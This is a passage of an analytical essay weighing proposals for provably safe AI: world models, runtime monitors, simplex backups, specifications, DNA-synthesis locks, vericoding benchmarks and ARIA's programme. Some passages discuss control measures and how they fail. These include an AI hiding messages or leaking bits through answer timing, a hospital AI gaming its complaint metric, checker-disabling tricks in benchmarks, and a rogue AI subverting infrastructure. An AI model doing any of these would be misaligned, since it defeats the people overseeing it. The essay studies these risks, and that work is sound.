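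If ε is 0.001, the formula guarantees a chance of safety of about 0.99 over 10 steps but only about 0.37 over 1,000. The true chance may be higher, since many errors in a model do no harm. To guarantee 0.99 over 1,000 steps, ε would have to be about one in 100,000. Nobody can prove that figure from within the model, so it has to come from evidence about the world, and Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds say that evidence is missing. An error rate measured on ordinary plans may also be too low for a capable AI, since an AI that searches through many plans may choose one that looks good only because the model is wrong about it.

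Dickson expects that any guarantees about physical behaviour will cover only short periods. Ammann considers this an open question and says that even short guarantees would be useful if operators keep renewing them. Shorter periods raise the overall probability only if something checks the model against the world along the way. Without such checks, a hundred periods of 10 steps still make 1,000 steps, and 0.99 multiplied by itself a hundred times is again about 0.37.

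A runtime monitor checks the model by comparing its predictions with sensor readings, and hands control to a simpler, more cautious backup when the two diverge. Ammann mentions a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, which trained in a simulation that represented the rubber of the bat with three extra springs. Nobody has proved how far the springs can differ from real rubber, but a monitor could detect the difference and switch controllers.

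She also describes the black-box simplex architecture, in which the verifier checks only a couple of steps ahead that the backup could still bring the system to safety. It never has to show that the main controller is safe in the long run. On the train, the main controller could be a network that nobody understands, as long as the emergency brake could always stop the train in time. If the brake could no longer do so after two more steps, it takes over after one.

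Hatfield-Dodds considers monitoring an excellent idea, but one that would be "entirely pointless" if anyone believed they had a guarantee. Monitoring is compatible with a guarantee, because the guarantee holds only while the model is right and monitoring can detect signs that the model is wrong. His remark does show how much of the safety then depends on ordinary engineering. A monitor detects only what its sensors measure. A backup helps only if the harm is still avoidable, so it can run a train more slowly after it brakes badly but can't recall a virus that has been released.

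### Whether the machine matches the proof

Anyone can check a mathematical proof, so Dalrymple and colleagues hope that proofs about AI systems will let rival companies or governments rely on each other's safety claims with little trust. Dickson asks how an inspector would know that a physical machine matches the one described in the proof. A manufacturing defect or secret backdoor could make its circuit board differ from the design, and the inspector might have to take the machine apart to find out. Someone using a chatbot over the internet can't even see the machine. Dickson concludes that proofs about deployed systems would need continuous physical inspection, which AI companies are unlikely to accept and which would create its own security risks.

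Ammann proposes using secure hardware attached to AI chips to tie each proof to its machine by cryptographic authentication. A substituted machine would be detected because it would lack the secret key. But a valid signature shows only that a device holds the key, not that its wiring follows the design, and Ammann accepts that people must also be able to trust that nobody has tampered with the hardware.

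That condition is hard to meet. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro want proof that a device would detect every physically possible attack, with sensors for temperature, pressure, acceleration, radiation, and electric and magnetic fields, but they list this among their unsolved challenge problems. Until somebody solves it, people who rely on a proof must also trust the factory or, as Dickson says, send inspectors.

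### Writing down what "safe" means

Even a perfect world model would leave the specification gap, the difference between what a formal specification requires and what people meant by "safe". Dalrymple and colleagues illustrate it with a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and on their circumstances. "Harm" is also vague, and people disagree about borderline cases. The specification could instead forbid advice the chatbot believes to be harmful, but verifying this would take a reliable way to read a neural network's beliefs.

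Engineers often use a proxy, something easier to measure that usually correlates with what they want. Proxies tend to fail when they are optimised, an effect known as Goodhart's law. For example, a hospital AI required to keep recorded complaints below some limit could do so by making complaints harder to file. The number of complaints was a reasonable guide to patients' welfare only while nobody was trying to lower it. Proving that the AI meets its specification would not prevent this, because making complaints harder to file does meet the specification. Learning the specification from human choices is also difficult, because even unlimited amounts of most kinds of data fit several accounts of what people want.

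The replies mostly narrow what must be specified or proved. Ammann would specify which states a particular system must never enter and, separately, what it should achieve, rather than try to write down human preferences. The simplex design reduces the task further, to showing that a backup can recover. Dalrymple and colleagues add that a whole system can be easier to specify than its parts. Nobody can formally define what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly in every image, but "do not hit anyone" is much easier to express in terms of positions and speeds.

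AI could also help people find mistakes in a specification by producing surprising cases that the specification permits, or cases that two drafts treat differently. This would catch many oversights, but only if the AI produced the relevant cases and people recognised them as bad. Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher whom Ammann quotes, objects that proving safety in an open world would require a perfect measure of one's own ignorance. Ammann avoids that requirement by using narrower specifications and giving up on a general proof of safety.

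Narrow rules don't cover harm that happens elsewhere. A commenter on Dickson's essay pointed out that a programmer can prove that a program resists every possible attack on itself, because the programmer knows how it should behave. To prove that the same program won't trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database, the programmer would need a specification of everything that might break. Omohundro would instead prove that the database withstands whatever any program sends it. That problem is well defined, but solving it protects only the systems that people have already rebuilt. Omohundro expects the greatest danger in the years before the rebuilding is finished.

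### People in the model

Ammann limits the approach to domains that science understands well and that chaotic dynamics don't dominate. She suggests power grids, supply chains, and R&D processes. She considers it a poor fit for problems that depend on what particular individuals do, and for chatbots, because natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety.

Dalrymple and colleagues had hoped to account for human behaviour by defining a set of possible behaviours and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. The model for a self-driving car, for example, might allow a pedestrian to step in any direction at up to a certain speed, without explaining why they would. This works for movement but is much less promising for persuasion, because a set broad enough to be sound would have to include a person who does whatever the AI suggests, and hardly any useful conversation could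 then be proved safe.

Another commenter asked Ammann how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or a specification that stops an AI from exploiting it. Her defence against hidden messages partly answers this. If the AI must prove both that its answer is correct and that no other answer is, it can only give that answer or decline, so it controls at most one bit. Where requiring a unique answer is too strict, she would instead limit the number of bits the AI controls, which is ten bits if it may choose among 1,024 valid designs.

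A reader of the exchange inferred from this that people are safe if they receive fewer than N bits chosen by the AI, but noted that nobody knows N and that an AI could leak more bits by varying how long it takes to answer. Counting the bits also doesn't show how they affect the person who reads them. The commenter who raised the question wanted to know what share of economically valuable work would remain if people used such AIs only for tasks with provably correct and unique answers. Ammann's essay gives no estimate, though she expects that many narrow applications could together cover a wide range.

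Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates point to closed, well-understood domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but to the dangers of AI in general to argue that it is important. He adds that the two claims often come from different people. Ammann answers that narrow uses such as secure software and protected infrastructure would also reduce the wider danger.

### DNA synthesis

DNA synthesisers make genetic material to order, and both sides use them as a test case. In their virus scenario, Tegmark and Omohundro called for designs "provably safe for humans" and synthesisers with "a proof of safety". Dickson reads this as a promise that a machine could never make harmful DNA. He argues that predicting exactly what a new virus does would require simulating it inside a whole human body for years of simulated time. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in a single, unusually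 simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds reads the proposal the same way and says it would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

David Manheim complained that Dickson was refuting a claim that Dalrymple and colleagues had not made in their 2024 paper. He said they proposed checking narrower questions, and he cited their passage about synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. But the paper also includes a worked example in which an AI verifies that a sequence's risk of harmful uses stays below a set limit, relative to a model of how molecular structure relates to disease. Manheim is therefore right about the synthesiser proposal, but Dickson's doubts about biological knowledge still apply to the worked example.

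Ammann argues that a biological safety test need not simulate a body. Her model would check only whether any protein encoded by a genetic sequence could help a virus enter a human cell, and the machine would reject the sequence unless the model clearly ruled this out. This is a sound overapproximation if the model never misses a dangerous protein, but it would also block some useful gene therapies. She would therefore add a way to approve sequences for which a matching antibody exists. She concedes that the full scheme is too hard for current methods.

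In a comment on Ammann's reply, Omohundro denied that he and Tegmark meant a synthesiser to work out which sequences are safe. He said they assumed a list approved by something like a biosafety board, and the proof would show that nobody, including a rogue AI, could make the synthesiser produce anything not on it. The 2023 wording about synthesisers fits this account, but it is hard to read "provably safe for humans" as meaning only that a sequence is on an approved list.

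| Version | What a proof would guarantee | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Dickson's reading | The machine never makes DNA that harms people | Whether anyone could ever build the model |
| Named pathogens, in Dalrymple and colleagues | The machine never makes a pathogen on the list | Every pathogen that nobody has listed |
| Cell-entry test, from Ammann | No sequence that passes gives a virus a way into human cells, if the protein model is sound | Toxins, and harm to crops or animals |
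| Omohundro's approved list | The machine makes only sequences on the list | Whether the board judged each one correctly |

Omohundro's version is the most practical, because its proof concerns a lock and a list instead of the human body. The board still has to deal with the biology, using experiments and expert judgement. The guarantee covers only machines fitted with the lock, and it still needs tamper-proof hardware that nobody has yet proved secure. A laboratory that wanted to test a new medicine would have to wait for the board's approval before its machine would make the sequence.

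## What has been proved so far

The 2023 and 2024 proposals both rest on a forecast that AI will soon make proofs, world models and specifications easy to write. Dickson agreed about proofs, but saw no sign that AI would make models or specifications easy to write before it became superintelligent, which he thought would be too late. In early 2025 Hatfield-Dodds called the whole agenda "vaporware", software that people announce but never deliver, and asked to see a demonstration project. Another commenter thought this unfair because the 2024 paper was less than a year old and projects funded by ARIA and others would serve as tests.

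### The price of a proof

The usual benchmark is seL4, the verified operating-system core that Tegmark and Omohundro cite. It has 8,700 lines of C. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying it took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Few software projects can afford that much expert labor, which works out to 23 lines of proof for each line of code and a person-year for about every 435 lines of code.

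Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models because their mistakes do no harm, since the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model tries again. This has since worked on a large scale. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with Claude. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof as correct after several independent checks, without having to trust Alpöge or Claude.

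Mathematicians had agreed on what these two theorems state long before anyone proved them, but few programs have an agreed statement of what they should do.

### Code written to a specification

In a November 2025 talk, Tegmark reported that AI could write verified code for 82 per cent of tasks in the language Dafny, 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean. In this approach, which he calls "vericoding", a person writes the formal specification and an AI writes both the program and the proof. The figures come from *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote.

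The benchmark has 12,504 specifications, taken from older verification benchmarks, programming exercises and the documentation of mathematical software. In one task, the model must write a function that adds two binary numbers. The specification requires the output to contain only 0s and 1s and to equal the sum of the inputs. When the checker rejected an answer, the model was given the error messages and tried again, usually up to five attempts in all. An answer counted as a success only if it passed both the checker and a screen for tricks such as a command that switches the checker off.

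In Tegmark's percentages, a task counts as solved if any of nine models solved it. The best single model did noticeably worse, and arithmetic on very long numbers was hard for all nine.

| Language | Solved by at least one model | Best single model | Long-number arithmetic, at least one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82.2% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 48.4% |
| Rust, with the verifier Verus | 44.3% | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 4.8% |
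| Lean | 26.8% | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 12.9% |

In Dafny and Verus, an automated solver fills in much of the proof, while in Lean the author has to supply the steps. Verus is harder than Dafny partly because it uses machine numbers, which overflow when they get too large. Bursuc and colleagues suspect that the low Lean score reflects training on mathematics instead of code.

Most of the tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code, and success rates fell as solutions got longer. But all nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores probably understate what AI can do now. Tegmark also cited a rise from 68 to 96 per cent in about a year on the easier task of verifying existing code. That comparison slightly overstates the improvement, because the 68 per cent is one model's score and the 96 per cent combines results from several. The best single model reached 89 per cent.

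The specifications were less reliable than the proofs. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of successful answers and found that about 9 per cent had specifications too weak to capture what their writers intended. Another 15 per cent had specifications that language models had translated badly from another language. Roughly a quarter of the sampled proofs were therefore valid but proved the wrong property, so the specification gap arises even in programs only a page or two long.

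### Proofs for 123 libraries

A much larger test came in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal-methods company, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (2026).

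The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software. Each has one or more small test programs that take a block of bytes and pass it to the library's functions. A fuzzer runs such a program on many inputs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that the program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers write into the code). There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, so no fuzzer could try them all. In the process, Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

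The proofs are about compiled code, the instructions that the chip actually runs, so nobody has to trust the compiler. They also have several limits:

- They cover code compiled for RISC-V chips, while most computers and phones use other designs.
- The chip and the Linux operating system around the program are mathematical models, so a fault in a real chip could still cause a crash.
- The test programs run a single thread, which leaves out bugs that appear only when two parts of a program run at once.
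- Another program may call the library in ways that the test program never does.

The proofs also don't show that a library gives the right answer. An image decoder that returned a blank picture for every file would pass. The seL4 proof established much more, that the kernel does what its specification requires, so comparing the two projects by lines of proof means little. Even so, experts used to spend years on this kind of verification for a single project, and Claude did it for 123, so the forecast about proofs now looks right.

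The project provides much less evidence about specifications, because it needed hardly any new ones. "Doesn't crash" means the same thing for every library, and the test programs already existed. In November 2025, Tegmark's group was verifying a harder case, the messaging app Signal. An app that never crashes can still deliver a message to the wrong person, so somebody has to write down what the app should do.

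*Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) reported that many researchers expected AI to prove theorems as well as people with PhDs in about two years, which was roughly right. It also sketched a hopeful scenario in which a model fine-tuned in 2025 would rewrite the world's software with proofs attached, and software vulnerabilities would rapidly disappear. Proofs that 123 libraries survive their test programs fall far short of that scenario.

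### From networks to code

Vericoding is also less ambitious than Tegmark and Omohundro's original plan to turn what a trained network has learned into verified software. In 2024 Eric Michaud, Tegmark and colleagues published an automated method for doing this with small recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time. The method converts the network into a finite-state machine, then searches for a short Python program that behaves the same way. It succeeded on 32 of 62 simple algorithmic tasks. The networks were tiny compared with a language model, and the tasks could be solved by short programs.

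In vericoding, a model writes a program to meet a specification supplied by someone else. Nobody examines the inside of the network, and the proof would be just as good if a person had written the program. High scores are therefore weak evidence about what share of a network's own knowledge can be turned into code. In his 2025 talk, Tegmark conjectured that this share grows with intelligence: cats can't code, people can write down a modest part of what they know, and a superintelligence could write down much more. He offered no measurements. People recognise faces easily but can't write down how they do it, so the skills that made neural networks worth building may be the last to be turned into code.

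Another option is to leave the network as it is and prove limits on its output. The simplest method follows a range of possible values through the calculation, but the ranges tend to grow. Omohundro gave the example of x − x, where x lies between 0 and 1. The answer is always 0, but simple interval arithmetic treats the two x's as unrelated and returns a range from −1 to 1. A critic objected that over a whole language model such ranges would grow until they excluded nothing, and that tracking every correlation would take exponential time. Omohundro pointed to better techniques, such as splitting the input range, though for transformers he still prefers checking the outputs.

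### World models at ARIA

The largest attempt to build all three parts of the 2024 framework is ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA (2024) announced three technical areas. One would make tools for writing world models, specifications and proof certificates, another would develop a general-purpose workflow for AI systems to use those tools, and the last would test the results on real problems, including physical ones. ARIA's chief executive, Ilan Gur, hoped for a proof of concept that would change how people think about AI safety.

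Only the tools have survived roughly as planned. ARIA cancelled the area that was to develop the workflow. It also dropped the second round of funding for physical applications, although the first-round projects will run to their scheduled end. Those applications were meant to show that people could get the benefits of powerful AI through a channel with quantitative guarantees, at much less risk than through a general chat interface. The plan assumed that the riskiest AI would stay off the open market, and ARIA now says that the pace of progress has falsified that hypothesis.

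So far the programme has produced mostly foundational work. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists work on the mathematics of probability, specification languages and certificates, some of it finished. The theory teams are meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of languages in which people and AI can write world models and specifications. The most concrete application is in pharmaceutical supply chains, where a team interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of their supply-chain processes and identified promising uses. The team is still building and testing solutions with industrial partners. ARIA reports no finished system that combines a world model, a specification and a verifier in a physical setting.

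In the 2026 thesis, Ammann explains how proofs might cover a physical system controlled by a neural network, and proposes certificates modelled on Lyapunov functions. Such a function gives every state of a system a number, which is zero at the desired state and positive everywhere else. If the number falls at every step, the system can't drift away from the desired state. For a swinging pendulum with friction, the energy is such a function. Finding one for a power grid may be impractical by hand, but an AI can be trained to search for one, and checking it is much easier. As with any such proof, though, the guarantee holds only for the model of the grid.

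Ammann also writes that as proofs become easier to produce, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people then have to audit carefully. Dickson predicted something similar. Dickson's argument about timing is harder to judge. He reasoned that experts had already spent millions of hours modelling physics and biology, so adding many AI experts might not transform the field. AI may well speed up the mathematics more than he expected, but someone still has to measure how real cells and brakes behave.

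ARIA changed course because AI was advancing so fast, not because anyone had built a world model and seen it fail, so the pivot is weak evidence against the framework. But some of the tests meant to address the charge that the framework is vaporware will not happen as planned. That charge is out of date for verified software but still fair for AI that acts in the physical world under a proof. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and its first applications will be in cybersecurity, where the world model can be small.

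### A bet on a lock

Goldhaber and Omohundro's list of projects includes a mechanical lock that provably cannot be picked. In August 2024, Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet that nobody would attempt it, or that the attempt would fail in design or manufacture or the lock would be picked. Omohundro declined, saying he thought the projects should happen, not that they would. Goldhaber accepted, staking $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000. At those odds, Hatfield-Dodds needed to be about 91 per cent sure of winning to expect to break even.

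Goldhaber's opponent wins the bet at the end of 2026 unless there is a formally verified lock design, with a proof that no one can pick it mechanically, and at least three working copies. The design must allow at least a thousand different secure keys. If the locks exist, experts, who may study the design beforehand, have until the end of 2027 to pick one. Goldhaber wins if credible attempts fail. In early December 2026, the first deadline was still a few weeks away.

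A lock is a good test because it is simple, physical and under attack by an intelligent opponent. It was hard to specify what counted as picking it. One reader asked whether a special device that opened the lock by an unexpected mechanical method would count, and suggested ruling out a robot arm that takes the key from Hatfield-Dodds's pocket. Another replied that defining "pick" was a large part of the problem, and the two sides left disputes to an arbiter. If Hatfield-Dodds wins because nobody made a lock, we will learn little about whether such a proof is possible, since people may just not have spent time on it.

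### Whether verified tools can compete

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software written by AI but denies that it can replace work on the safety of general AI. He doubts that explicit software can compete with machine learning. He also thinks an AI confined to being a tool won't stay one, because somebody will ask it for the best action to take, have it write the answer as commands for a robot, and run the whole process in a loop.

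Omohundro replied that people don't have to give up machine learning. He said a powerful AI could accept only formally stated problems and return solutions with proofs, and claimed that this would solve any problem people want solved as well as an AI with its own goals would. He took the worry about loops seriously. Governments could regulate trillion-dollar data centres if dangerous AI needed them, but he thought, based on recent small models, that even an AI on a phone might do harm. He therefore proposed building infrastructure that such an AI can't subvert, whatever loop it runs in.

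Proofs that are easy to produce help people build software that resists attack, which protects them from AIs that nobody has verified. Another commenter pointed out that such software also makes it harder for a hostile state to steal a powerful model. But Omohundro's claim about competitiveness depends on people being able to state their problems formally, and the progress since 2023 has mostly been on problems that somebody had already stated formally. A company that wants an AI to negotiate a contract or comfort a customer has no such specification to give it. Its competitors can use an ordinary model today, and ARIA's own change of plan suggests that they will.
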